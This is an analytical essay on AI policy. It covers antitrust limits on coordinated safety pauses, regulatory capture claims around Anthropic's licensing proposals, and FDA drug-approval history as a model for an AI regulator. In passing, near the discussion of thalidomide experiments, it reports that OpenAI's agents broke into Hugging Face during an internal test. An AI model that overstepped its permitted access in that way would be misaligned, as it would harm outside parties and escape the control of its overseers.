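Anthropic's draft bill from the autumn would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Because the law would require these measures, developers would not need to agree on them among themselves. But the bill would not set a common pace. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon do great harm, which the bill defines as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law Amodei outlined at the end of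 November goes further, because its waiting period would slow every frontier developer by the same rule.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker than a law. Their guidelines on collaboration between competitors described some arrangements they would normally leave alone, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. They had issued no replacement when *The "Safety" Cartel* appeared. One proposal, from the research centre ICLE, would protect research collaborations between companies that together hold up to 25 per cent of the market. The leading AI companies would probably exceed that share.

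Most of the experts the Chamber quoted in November opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance. Some suggested companies ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. A letter would help a company that mainly fears the federal government, but it would not stop subscribers or states from suing, so it offers less protection than an exemption. The letter's usefulness also depends on who runs the agencies. Clubic cites a journalist's report that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a conference that Trump would have the final say on AI policy.

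The FTC is already investigating AI companies, but for possible violations of consumer protection law rather than for forming a cartel. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported the inquiry at the end of September. Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, it wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and expects to subpoena other organisations later.

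### The car makers' tanks

Companies that cooperate to reduce a harm may agree to reduce it no further than the law requires. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. German car makers worked together on this technology, and the European Commission had no objection to some of that work, such as designing a standard filler neck. But between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group also coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that its rivals would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

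In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, or about a billion dollars. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

AI companies could make the same mistake with safety tests. Suppose four companies agree to test every new model for at least 20 days. Each can still test for 40 days and tell its customers so, but if they agree on exactly 20, none of them can win customers by being more careful. The minimum could become a fixed number without anyone changing the text, because a company that tests for 40 days loses 20 days of sales while its rivals can say they meet the industry standard. Alford warns that a joint decision not to introduce safety measures could lead to charges of quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products.

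The car makers' case shows how hard it would be to write a safe exemption, since the companies used the same meetings to develop a useful standard and reach an illegal agreement. It is not a direct precedent against pacing, because their agreement left more pollution in the air, while a slowdown in AI capabilities might reduce harm. A 1969 American case is closer to an agreed slowdown. The Justice Department accused US car makers of using a joint research project to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation was true.

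The European case also matters because the leading AI companies sell in Europe, where an exemption from US law would not protect them.

### From shared tests to agreed dates

The AI researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the danger was under control. The legal risk grows as companies commit themselves more firmly to such a scheme.

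Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. If companies sign an agreement to pause together, a court might find it illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's model off the market. Felstead notes that duties to notify, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

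The table ranks forms of cooperation by their likely risk under US law.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company admits its own evaluators | Very low | Rivals agree on nothing | An evaluator passes one company's plans to another |
| Companies share incident reports | Low | Facts about past failures limit nobody's output | Reports reveal release dates or unreleased models |
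| Companies develop shared tests | Low | Each company decides what to do about the results | Members design a test to keep out a rival |
| Companies adopt common danger thresholds but respond separately | Medium | Their releases may slow down together | A private understanding about how to respond, or a ceiling on safety work |
| Companies promise to pause at a common threshold | High | One company's result restricts the others | The pause also covers models that pose no similar danger |
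| Companies agree on release dates or a common speed | Highest | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy | The companies have no joint safety project that needs the delay |

Incident reports and shared tests could make AI safer, but they slow it down only if a company acts on what it learns. A company that wants its rivals to slow down too can announce its own pause and hope they follow, but the wording of the announcement affects the legal risk. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That comes close to an offer, which rivals could accept by slowing down. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is legally safer because it did not depend on what other companies did, but that also put less pressure on rivals to follow.

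## Regulatory capture in theory and in AI policy

Companies may ask the government for a limit that they could not legally agree on among themselves. Critics of Amodei's plan think Anthropic is asking for such a limit to steer regulation towards its own interests, which would be regulatory capture. Supporters of stricter rules accuse other AI companies of using their influence to prevent regulation that the public needs. Both accusations draw on a theory that economists developed in the 1970s, and both are hard to prove.

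### Why industries win regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because they profit from it. A government can give an industry money, fix its prices, hold back substitutes for its products or keep out new competitors. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer protection from competitors to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share. He noted that the board that licensed American airlines had not approved any new major carriers since Congress created it in 1938.

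Industries tend to win these privileges because each company has a lot at stake and each customer has very little. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where more farmers had trucks. They also tended to be higher where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, because trucks threatened those railways less.

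But regulators sometimes disappoint the industries they oversee. Sam Peltzman explained this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) by pointing out that officials also lose support when customers pay more. Take the earlier example of the market for AI work, where a unit costs $20 to supply and customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. Suppose a dollar of profit for the companies wins an official *w* times as much support as a dollar of benefit to customers. She will choose the price that maximises:

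*w*(*p* − 20)(100 − *p*) + (100 − *p*)²/2

The first part is the companies' profit, multiplied by *w*, and the second is what customers gain from buying at that price. If *w* is 1, she sets the price at $20, the same as under competition, and if *w* is 1.5, she sets it at $40. She would set the monopoly price of $60 only if customers' support counted for nothing.

Customers gain from such an official only if they would have paid more without her. She would double the price in a competitive market but cut a monopoly's price by a third. A regulator that leans towards the industry can therefore be better for the public than no regulator.

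The theory gives no clear prediction for AI, because opponents of a slowdown also have a lot at stake. Chip makers, investors in rival developers and large companies that buy AI services would all lose money if progress slowed, and they can afford lobbyists too.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that an industry is more likely to get a rule it wants when others sincerely support the same rule. His example was laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor while the shops are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

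In 1977, for example, Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and coal producers in the eastern United States wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let power stations switch to cleaner coal from the West. Congress had a good reason to reduce pollution, but the method it chose protected the eastern producers.

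The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast people who fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. Amodei could be both, so we can't judge a rule by his sincerity. A more useful test is whether any of the rule's requirements, like the one for scrubbers, protect particular companies without making anyone safer.

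### Money, information and outlook

Companies can capture a regulator with money. They can donate to the politicians who appoint its head or set its budget, and an official may go easy on a company that could later hire her.

Companies can also capture regulators with information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) credits the law professor Wendy Wagner with the idea of "information capture", in which well-funded companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that AI regulators are especially exposed to this because they struggle to hire specialists, and even a good specialist in an agency cannot see how companies adjust their systems in practice. Officials therefore ask the companies, which may present their own habits as best practice because they know competitors will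 find those habits hard to copy.

Amodei's proposals fit this pattern in one respect. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), he lists what Anthropic already does and asks Congress to require much the same of every frontier developer. One innocent explanation is that lawmakers would want to start with measures someone has tried, and Diario TI notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments. But Anthropic also controls what others can learn from those experiments. When METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

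Finally, officials may come to share the industry's view of the world, even if nobody pays or misleads them. The law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture. He thought financial regulators had been too trusting before the 2008 crisis partly because they admired bankers, mixed with them and saw them as people like themselves.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article on a conservative site, similarly claims that the people who might evaluate AI models depend on Anthropic's money or have ties to its leaders. It also claims that many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. Such ties could make an evaluator trust Anthropic too much, or demand more caution than the company wants. They are a reason to check her decisions, but they don't prove what she will decide.

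### What would prove capture

Showing that an industry has captured its regulator takes more than evidence that the industry likes a new rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require someone who alleges capture to first define the public interest in enough detail that others could dispute the definition. She must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, that the industry acted to bring about the change, and that its actions plausibly caused it.

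To show capture in the taxi licence example, a critic would need evidence that passengers were waiting too long, that the licensing board would otherwise have issued more licences, and that the drivers' association had changed the board's mind. Evidence that drivers earned more after the board stopped issuing licences would not be enough.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Proof that companies had distorted an AI safety law would therefore not by itself show that Congress should repeal it.

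### The claim that licensing would keep rivals out

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking capture for more than a year. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence for the level of alarm the company was spreading, and that October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His argument has five premises:

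1. Leading AI companies would earn more if fewer rivals could reach the frontier.
2. Licensing would keep out rivals that could otherwise reach it.
3. The danger from AI does not justify keeping them out.
4. The leading companies want licensing for this reason.
5. If lawmakers adopt licensing, it will be because of these companies' influence.

Few people would dispute that leading companies would profit from having fewer rivals, but whether licensing would give them that advantage depends on who needs a licence. In August 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models.

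An exemption for small companies protects them but can discourage them from growing. Suppose a law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million and costs each of them $50 million a year. A company that earns $490 million, and makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, would need to reach $740 million before its added profit covered that cost. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by adding duties gradually as a company grows.

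A regulator might also lower the threshold later. Critics raised this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would require full licensing only from companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also give the critics what they want, a guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government later learns about it. He is right, but Congress could still make the threshold hard to change.

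Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though large chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules, which shows that regulation and competition can coexist. However, opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and a chef does not need approval for each new dish. Drug and aircraft regulation is a better comparison because regulators in those industries approve each product.

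Chinese competition makes licensing a less attractive way to keep out rivals. Freedom Bunker notes that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese open models cost up to 30 times less to use than American ones. If customers could switch to these models, a licence would bring an American company little extra profit. But Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Together, the two policies could protect leading American companies better than either alone.

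The two sides have moved closer on the danger itself. Dean Ball, who has long feared an excessive response to AI, argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that rare catastrophes are a classic case for regulation because markets and lawsuits often fail to prevent them. He also reports that Sacks, after seeing what Mythos could do, accepted that developers should release such models in stages. Sacks and Anthropic therefore agree that the public has an interest in restraining some releases, but they disagree about whether that requires an agency with the power to block a model.

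There is little evidence about the companies' motives. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Sacks noted that Amodei had not personally addressed the claim, but Baker's report is second-hand and Amodei's silence is weak evidence that it is true. Amodei's early calls for regulation are evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to protect a lead, although he may have expected Anthropic to gain one later.

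The premise about influence is the weakest. Congress had not passed a licensing law by early December 2026, so there was no change in federal law to attribute to the companies. The executive branch had its informal licensing system, but officials used it in June to freeze Anthropic's newest models, which a company that controlled its regulator is unlikely to have wanted.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the claim of capture is a prediction. It is a reasonable one, because the companies have a motive and the agency would depend on them for information. But critics have not shown that capture has happened, or that a licence with a size threshold would protect leading companies more than it would slow them down.

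### The queue and the regulator

Sacks also objects that licensing would be slow. He calls the proposed agency a "DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans wait for their driving licences. He expects companies to wait in line to have their models tested while China moves ahead. Such delays could happen even if the regulator were honest. They would also create economic rent for companies with models already on sale, and companies would compete for officials' favour if officials could choose whose models to test first.

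Amodei gives some support to this worry in the essay where he first proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. He complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through regulators, and that the discoveries AI makes possible would overload them. An AI agency could face the same problem if companies released models faster than it could test them. He proposes letting authorised private organisations do the testing, which might shorten the queue, but the government would then have to check those organisations.

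Sacks is less consistent about who would control the agency. In the interview that Freedom Bunker quotes, he said the plan's supporters compare it to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He called the "self" in self-regulation a "fig leaf" because the agency would really answer to the government, and then predicted "pure regulatory capture". Both claims could be true if the government ran the agency at first and later lost control of it to the companies. But a regulator that answers to the White House needs protection from politicians, while one that depends on the industry needs independent experts and money.

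Brivael Le Pogam considers the regulator the plan's single point of failure, no matter who controls it. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he believes that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, and that these companies would write the rules and shut everyone else out.

Amodei's June proposal partly addresses the risk of regulatory capture in two ways. First, the government could block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that makes those dangers worse. An official could not hold up a model because it might eliminate jobs or because a senator disliked its answers. Second, the law would include protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

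The freeze in June shows why a company might want such protection. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Anthropic's Fable model and approved it for launch only days before its release, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic argued that rival systems, including OpenAI's, could do what officials objected to. If the law had required the department to treat equally capable models alike, Anthropic could have asked a court to compare them.

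People who oppose Anthropic's proposals also criticised the freeze. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who objected to the escalation "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy".

But these protections mainly restrain politicians. An agency could treat every company equally and follow every procedure, and still use tests that leading companies designed around their own systems. The list of four risks does not prevent this either. Researchers disagree about how to test for loss of control, so whoever supplies the test will strongly influence which models pass. Le Pogam's objection therefore applies most to the risks that the agency understands least.

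### Capture that prevents rules

Matt Stoller, a critic of monopolies, fears that AI companies will decide how the government treats them. In Stoller (2026), *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, he calls this a more immediate danger than machines that destroy humanity. Companies with that much influence could ask for rules that are too strict for their rivals or too weak for themselves, or for no rules at all.

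Carpenter calls this second kind of influence corrosive capture. Companies may persuade lawmakers to drop a bill, remove its penalties or hand enforcement to an office with no staff. Their profits then come from avoiding the cost of safety, and outsiders bear the harm. The argument for expecting this in AI is much like the argument about licensing:

1. AI companies save money and time if they avoid binding safety rules.
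2. Some rules would prevent more harm than they cost.
3. The companies use their influence to weaken or stop those rules.
4. Lawmakers would otherwise have adopted them.

Corrosive capture is usually harder to detect, because a bill that never reaches a vote leaves little to study. The best cases to study are those where lawmakers had already written a stronger rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said the bill regulated models by their size instead of by the danger of their uses.

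New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to reduce the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of a year's sales.

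This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than the licensing claim does, because the policy changed and the industry had pushed for the change. But Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's, so the effect of the lobbying is uncertain. The industry was also divided. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass the RAISE Act.

Dickinson describes an earlier case from California, where in 2018 a property developer paid for a campaign to put strict privacy rules to a public vote. Legislators hurriedly passed their own privacy law to prevent the vote, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson uses the case to argue that laws written for a particular technology favour the largest companies. The case also shows how companies can benefit from supporting a law if the alternative is stricter.

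Dickinson would dispute that new rules are needed. He argues that courts can apply old laws on negligence, fraud and other harms to new technology, and that lawmakers have often overreacted, as they did to the printing press. If he is right, companies that block an AI law may be serving the public as well as themselves. His argument works better for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that defames someone, than for a disaster that would leave nobody able to pay damages.

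The FRONTIER Act could lead to either kind of capture. According to Mowshowitz, it would give enforcement to an under secretary of commerce and permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules. An under secretary who favoured the leading companies could use the licensing power against their rivals. One who did not want to enforce the law could do nothing, and no state could step in. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to demand more. That approach would reduce the second danger but expose smaller developers to several sets of rules.

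Companies can use talk of safety for both purposes. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, 2025) argues that developers use evaluations and other safety techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes executives' warnings as misdirection, and Barrett complains that executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. That criticism fits executives who warn of disaster but oppose binding rules better than it fits those who ask Congress to restrict their own companies.

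### What researchers have found

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would leave the country with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by shaping which issues officials considered, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten cited influence over academic research, and nine cited control of information. The study recorded what experts feared, but it did not measure whether the companies' efforts worked.

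Tran and colleagues looked for direct evidence of information capture. US agencies often ask for written comments before they make rules or issue guidance. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests about AI. After they removed short submissions, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, 2,664 remained. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of the same length.

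Companies cited less technical evidence in their comments than every other group except individuals. If they were overwhelming agencies with such evidence, they should have cited more of it than others did.

| Who commented | Citations compared with a business | Research articles cited compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times as many | 3.4 times as many |
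| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many | 5.6 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many | About the same |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many | 0.6 times as many |

Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations. They found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how often they cited their own research, although they had expected businesses to do so unusually often. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters made 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of the 38 were civil society organisations.

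The paper finds little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture AI policy. That conclusion is fair, but counting citations can miss the information that gives companies the most power. If a developer tells an agency what its unreleased model can do, there may be nothing to cite, and outsiders may have no way to check the claim. A short comment with no sources could then influence the agency more than a university's comment with many citations.

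The study also measured only what commenters sent, so it doesn't show how agencies used the comments. Earlier research on agencies' use of comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others which found that businesses have more influence over final rules than other commenters do. But they also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Officials may mention comments mainly to defend their rules in court.

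Companies have better ways to reach officials than public comments, including private meetings, the press and testimony to Congress. A study of comments therefore cannot rule out capture through these routes.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying spending. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent about $1.8 million in 2024 and Anthropic about $0.7 million. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million that year, although much of it concerned subjects other than AI. Companies do not have to disclose how much they spend on each subject.

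Much larger sums have gone into elections. Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the founding donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund's first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate funds to support candidates who favour the industry. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on that year's state elections.

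On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safety rules. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for two more proposals, on testing frontier models and on helping people who lose their jobs to AI. These figures predate the autumn campaign, so they do not show what either side had spent by election day.

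Based on early sums, donors who want fewer rules appear to have had several times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side. This makes corrosive capture at least as serious a concern as licensing that keeps out rivals. But the comparison leaves out other donors to safety groups, and money does not always buy results. Much of the spending may cancel out when two well-funded sides compete.

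Motives are as hard to infer from the donations as from a leading company's support for a common limit. An investor who gives money to fight state laws may believe the laws would cripple a useful technology, but he also owns shares in companies that would have to obey them.

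## Regulators that decide when products may appear

A regulator can hold back good products or approve dangerous ones even if no company has captured it. American regulators have decided for decades when new drugs, aircraft and hospitals may appear, and their mistakes suggest what an AI agency might get wrong.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a product that does harm or by delaying one that would do good. Suppose a new heart drug would save 500 lives a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 2,000 patients. Another year of tests would show whether it has the defect. Approving the drug now would lead to 100 deaths on average, and waiting would lead to 500, so the regulator should approve it.

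But if the official approves the drug and it has the defect, everyone will know who let it onto the market. If she waits, 500 people will die of heart disease, and their families will probably never learn that a drug could have saved them.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) quotes Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner, as saying that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that his staff had not tried to count them. Schmidt added that his staff could find no hearing in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

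Delays in approval are more visible when the people they harm know what they are missing. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) gives the example of ddI, an AIDS drug. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing ddI, and the agency approved it quickly.

Fear of criticism can also make a regulator too lenient. The economist Clare Leaver studied the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. Companies complain about decisions that cost them money, which may expose an official's mistakes, but they keep quiet about mistakes in their favour. An official who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to leave companies alone. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* reports that in states that shortened commissioners' terms, the share of companies facing a formal review of their prices fell from about 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per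 cent in 1990, compared with a fall from 57 to 25 per cent in states that kept long terms. Leaver thought it fair to rule out capture as the cause, but she was less sure that it was fear of complaints, because new commissioners may need time to learn the job.

An AI agency would face both pressures, and might give in to developers' complaints until the first disaster and then become too strict. American drug law developed in much this way. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, and tightened the law in 1962 because of thalidomide.

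### What the 1962 drug law cost

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because its maker had not tested it properly. But American companies could still give doctors unapproved drugs for experiments, with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, doctors received 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten American women who took them had babies with deformities.

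The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over experiments on people. It also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA failed to reject it in time. The AI framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised would have included the same kind of rule.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the 1962 law, based on how the number of new drugs had previously followed the growth of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He concluded that the law had caused the whole decline.

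The decline might still have been good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been persuading doctors to prescribe useless drugs, sales would have fallen as doctors learned from experience. But demand for the older drugs hardly fell in their first four years. He also checked the American Medical Association's evaluations, which expressed doubts about 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The law may have kept out some bad drugs, but even on pessimistic assumptions patients had wasted little money on them.

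Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition. They saved less than $75 million by avoiding useless drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on Americans' prescription spending. Drug makers did not seem to have gained much, so he found it hard to explain the law as an attempt to create a cartel.

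Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. Researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and better science was making safety tests more expensive.

They separated these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, they estimated that the American law had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced innovation,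 but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same, but according to Grabowski and colleagues, most academic lists showed a decline. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs in the two countries and concluded that American patients had lost more from caution than they had gained. But the products a regulator holds back usually include some that it was right to hold back. One of the drugs that critics said Americans were missing, a heart drug called practolol, turned out to damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

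According to FDA staff who spoke to Seidman, some of the delay came from one official who had been able to block new heart drugs. The agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. The official distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs on the market, so he was clearly not captured by the industry. The agency began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970, and Wardell acknowledged in 1974 that it had improved markedly.

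Stricter tests may also target the wrong danger. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, which favours free markets, quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed the tests required after 1962. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the birth defects it caused, and a typical drug application covered too few births to show them.

The thalidomide experiments are the closest parallel to AI, because they did harm before anyone had approved the drug. Similarly, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A regulator that controlled only the release of AI models would have had no authority over either kind of experiment.

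Peltzman's calculations are harder to apply to AI. He could compare the market for drugs before and after the law, and even a terrible drug harms mainly the people who take it and their children. Nobody has a record of AI disasters from which to estimate their frequency, and an AI model could harm people who have never used it. These differences strengthen the case for caution but make it harder to tell how much is enough. The harm from delay also varies a great deal. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, so an AI agency would need to treat a model that could help in an emergency differently from a slightly better chatbot.

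### User fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

Drugs did not become much more dangerous overall. The GAO found that safety withdrawals rose from 3.10 per cent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the change to 3.47 per cent of those approved in the eight years after it. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approval had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they thought the drugs later withdrawn might have caused the loss of 56,000 years of life.

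The deadlines seem to have done some harm. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three colleagues found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to need severe safety warnings later or to leave the market. FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of this finding. Reviews of difficult drugs may also be more likely to run up to the deadline, so the deadlines may not have caused all the later problems.

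The two results are compatible because extra reviewers can save months without making reviews worse, while a deadline can still rush the decisions that most need thought. Similarly, if the agency had to decide by the end of a 60-day or 90-day wait for AI models, it would be under pressure to approve models it had not finished checking.

An AI agency would also have far less time. Under its deadlines, the FDA has six months or more to review the results of trials that have often taken years. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would have to cover both the tests and the decision. Fees from developers could pay for more staff, but that would not help if the tests took longer than the waiting period.

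### Why a fair regulator favours familiar companies

Large, long-established drug companies get their products approved faster than newcomers. Carpenter showed that this gap, which critics often take as evidence of regulatory capture, would exist even if the regulator cared only about its reputation for protecting the public and treated every company alike.

In his model, a drug's danger depends partly on the drug and partly on how careful its maker is. The regulator learns about the danger from trials, and approves the drug when the estimated danger is low enough that further waiting is no longer worthwhile. The less it knows, the more it gains by waiting. If its uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, is *s*, and the trials have a variance of σ², its uncertainty after *t* months is:

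1/(1/*s* + *t*/σ²)

Suppose σ² is 12. A drug from an unknown company starts with an uncertainty of 2, while a drug from a familiar company starts with 1 because the regulator has already seen many of that company's products. The unknown company's drug needs six months of trials to reach the certainty that the familiar company's drug had on the first day. Familiarity can even outweigh a slightly worse than average safety record, because the regulator learns less by waiting when it already knows the company.

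Carpenter's other explanation is that a regulator has less reason to hurry once an earlier drug has cured many of the patients. If 1,000 people have a disease that nobody can treat, and the first drug cures 60 per cent of them, approving it helps 600 people. A second drug that cures 70 per cent is better, but it would help only 280 of the 400 who are left. Large companies benefit because they tend to enter new markets first.

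Large companies also cope better with delay, which can cripple a start-up that has nothing else to sell. One company needed a 27-page application for a drug in 1938, but more than 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. Carpenter cites a study that found the 1962 law reduced new products from small companies more than those from large ones.

An AI agency could approve OpenAI's models in half the time it took to approve a newcomer's without having been captured by OpenAI. Whether or not it had been captured, the newcomer would be just as far behind, and the economic rent from OpenAI's lead would be just as large. Carpenter does not rule out capture, and thinks that a company's political influence and these innocent advantages can reinforce each other.

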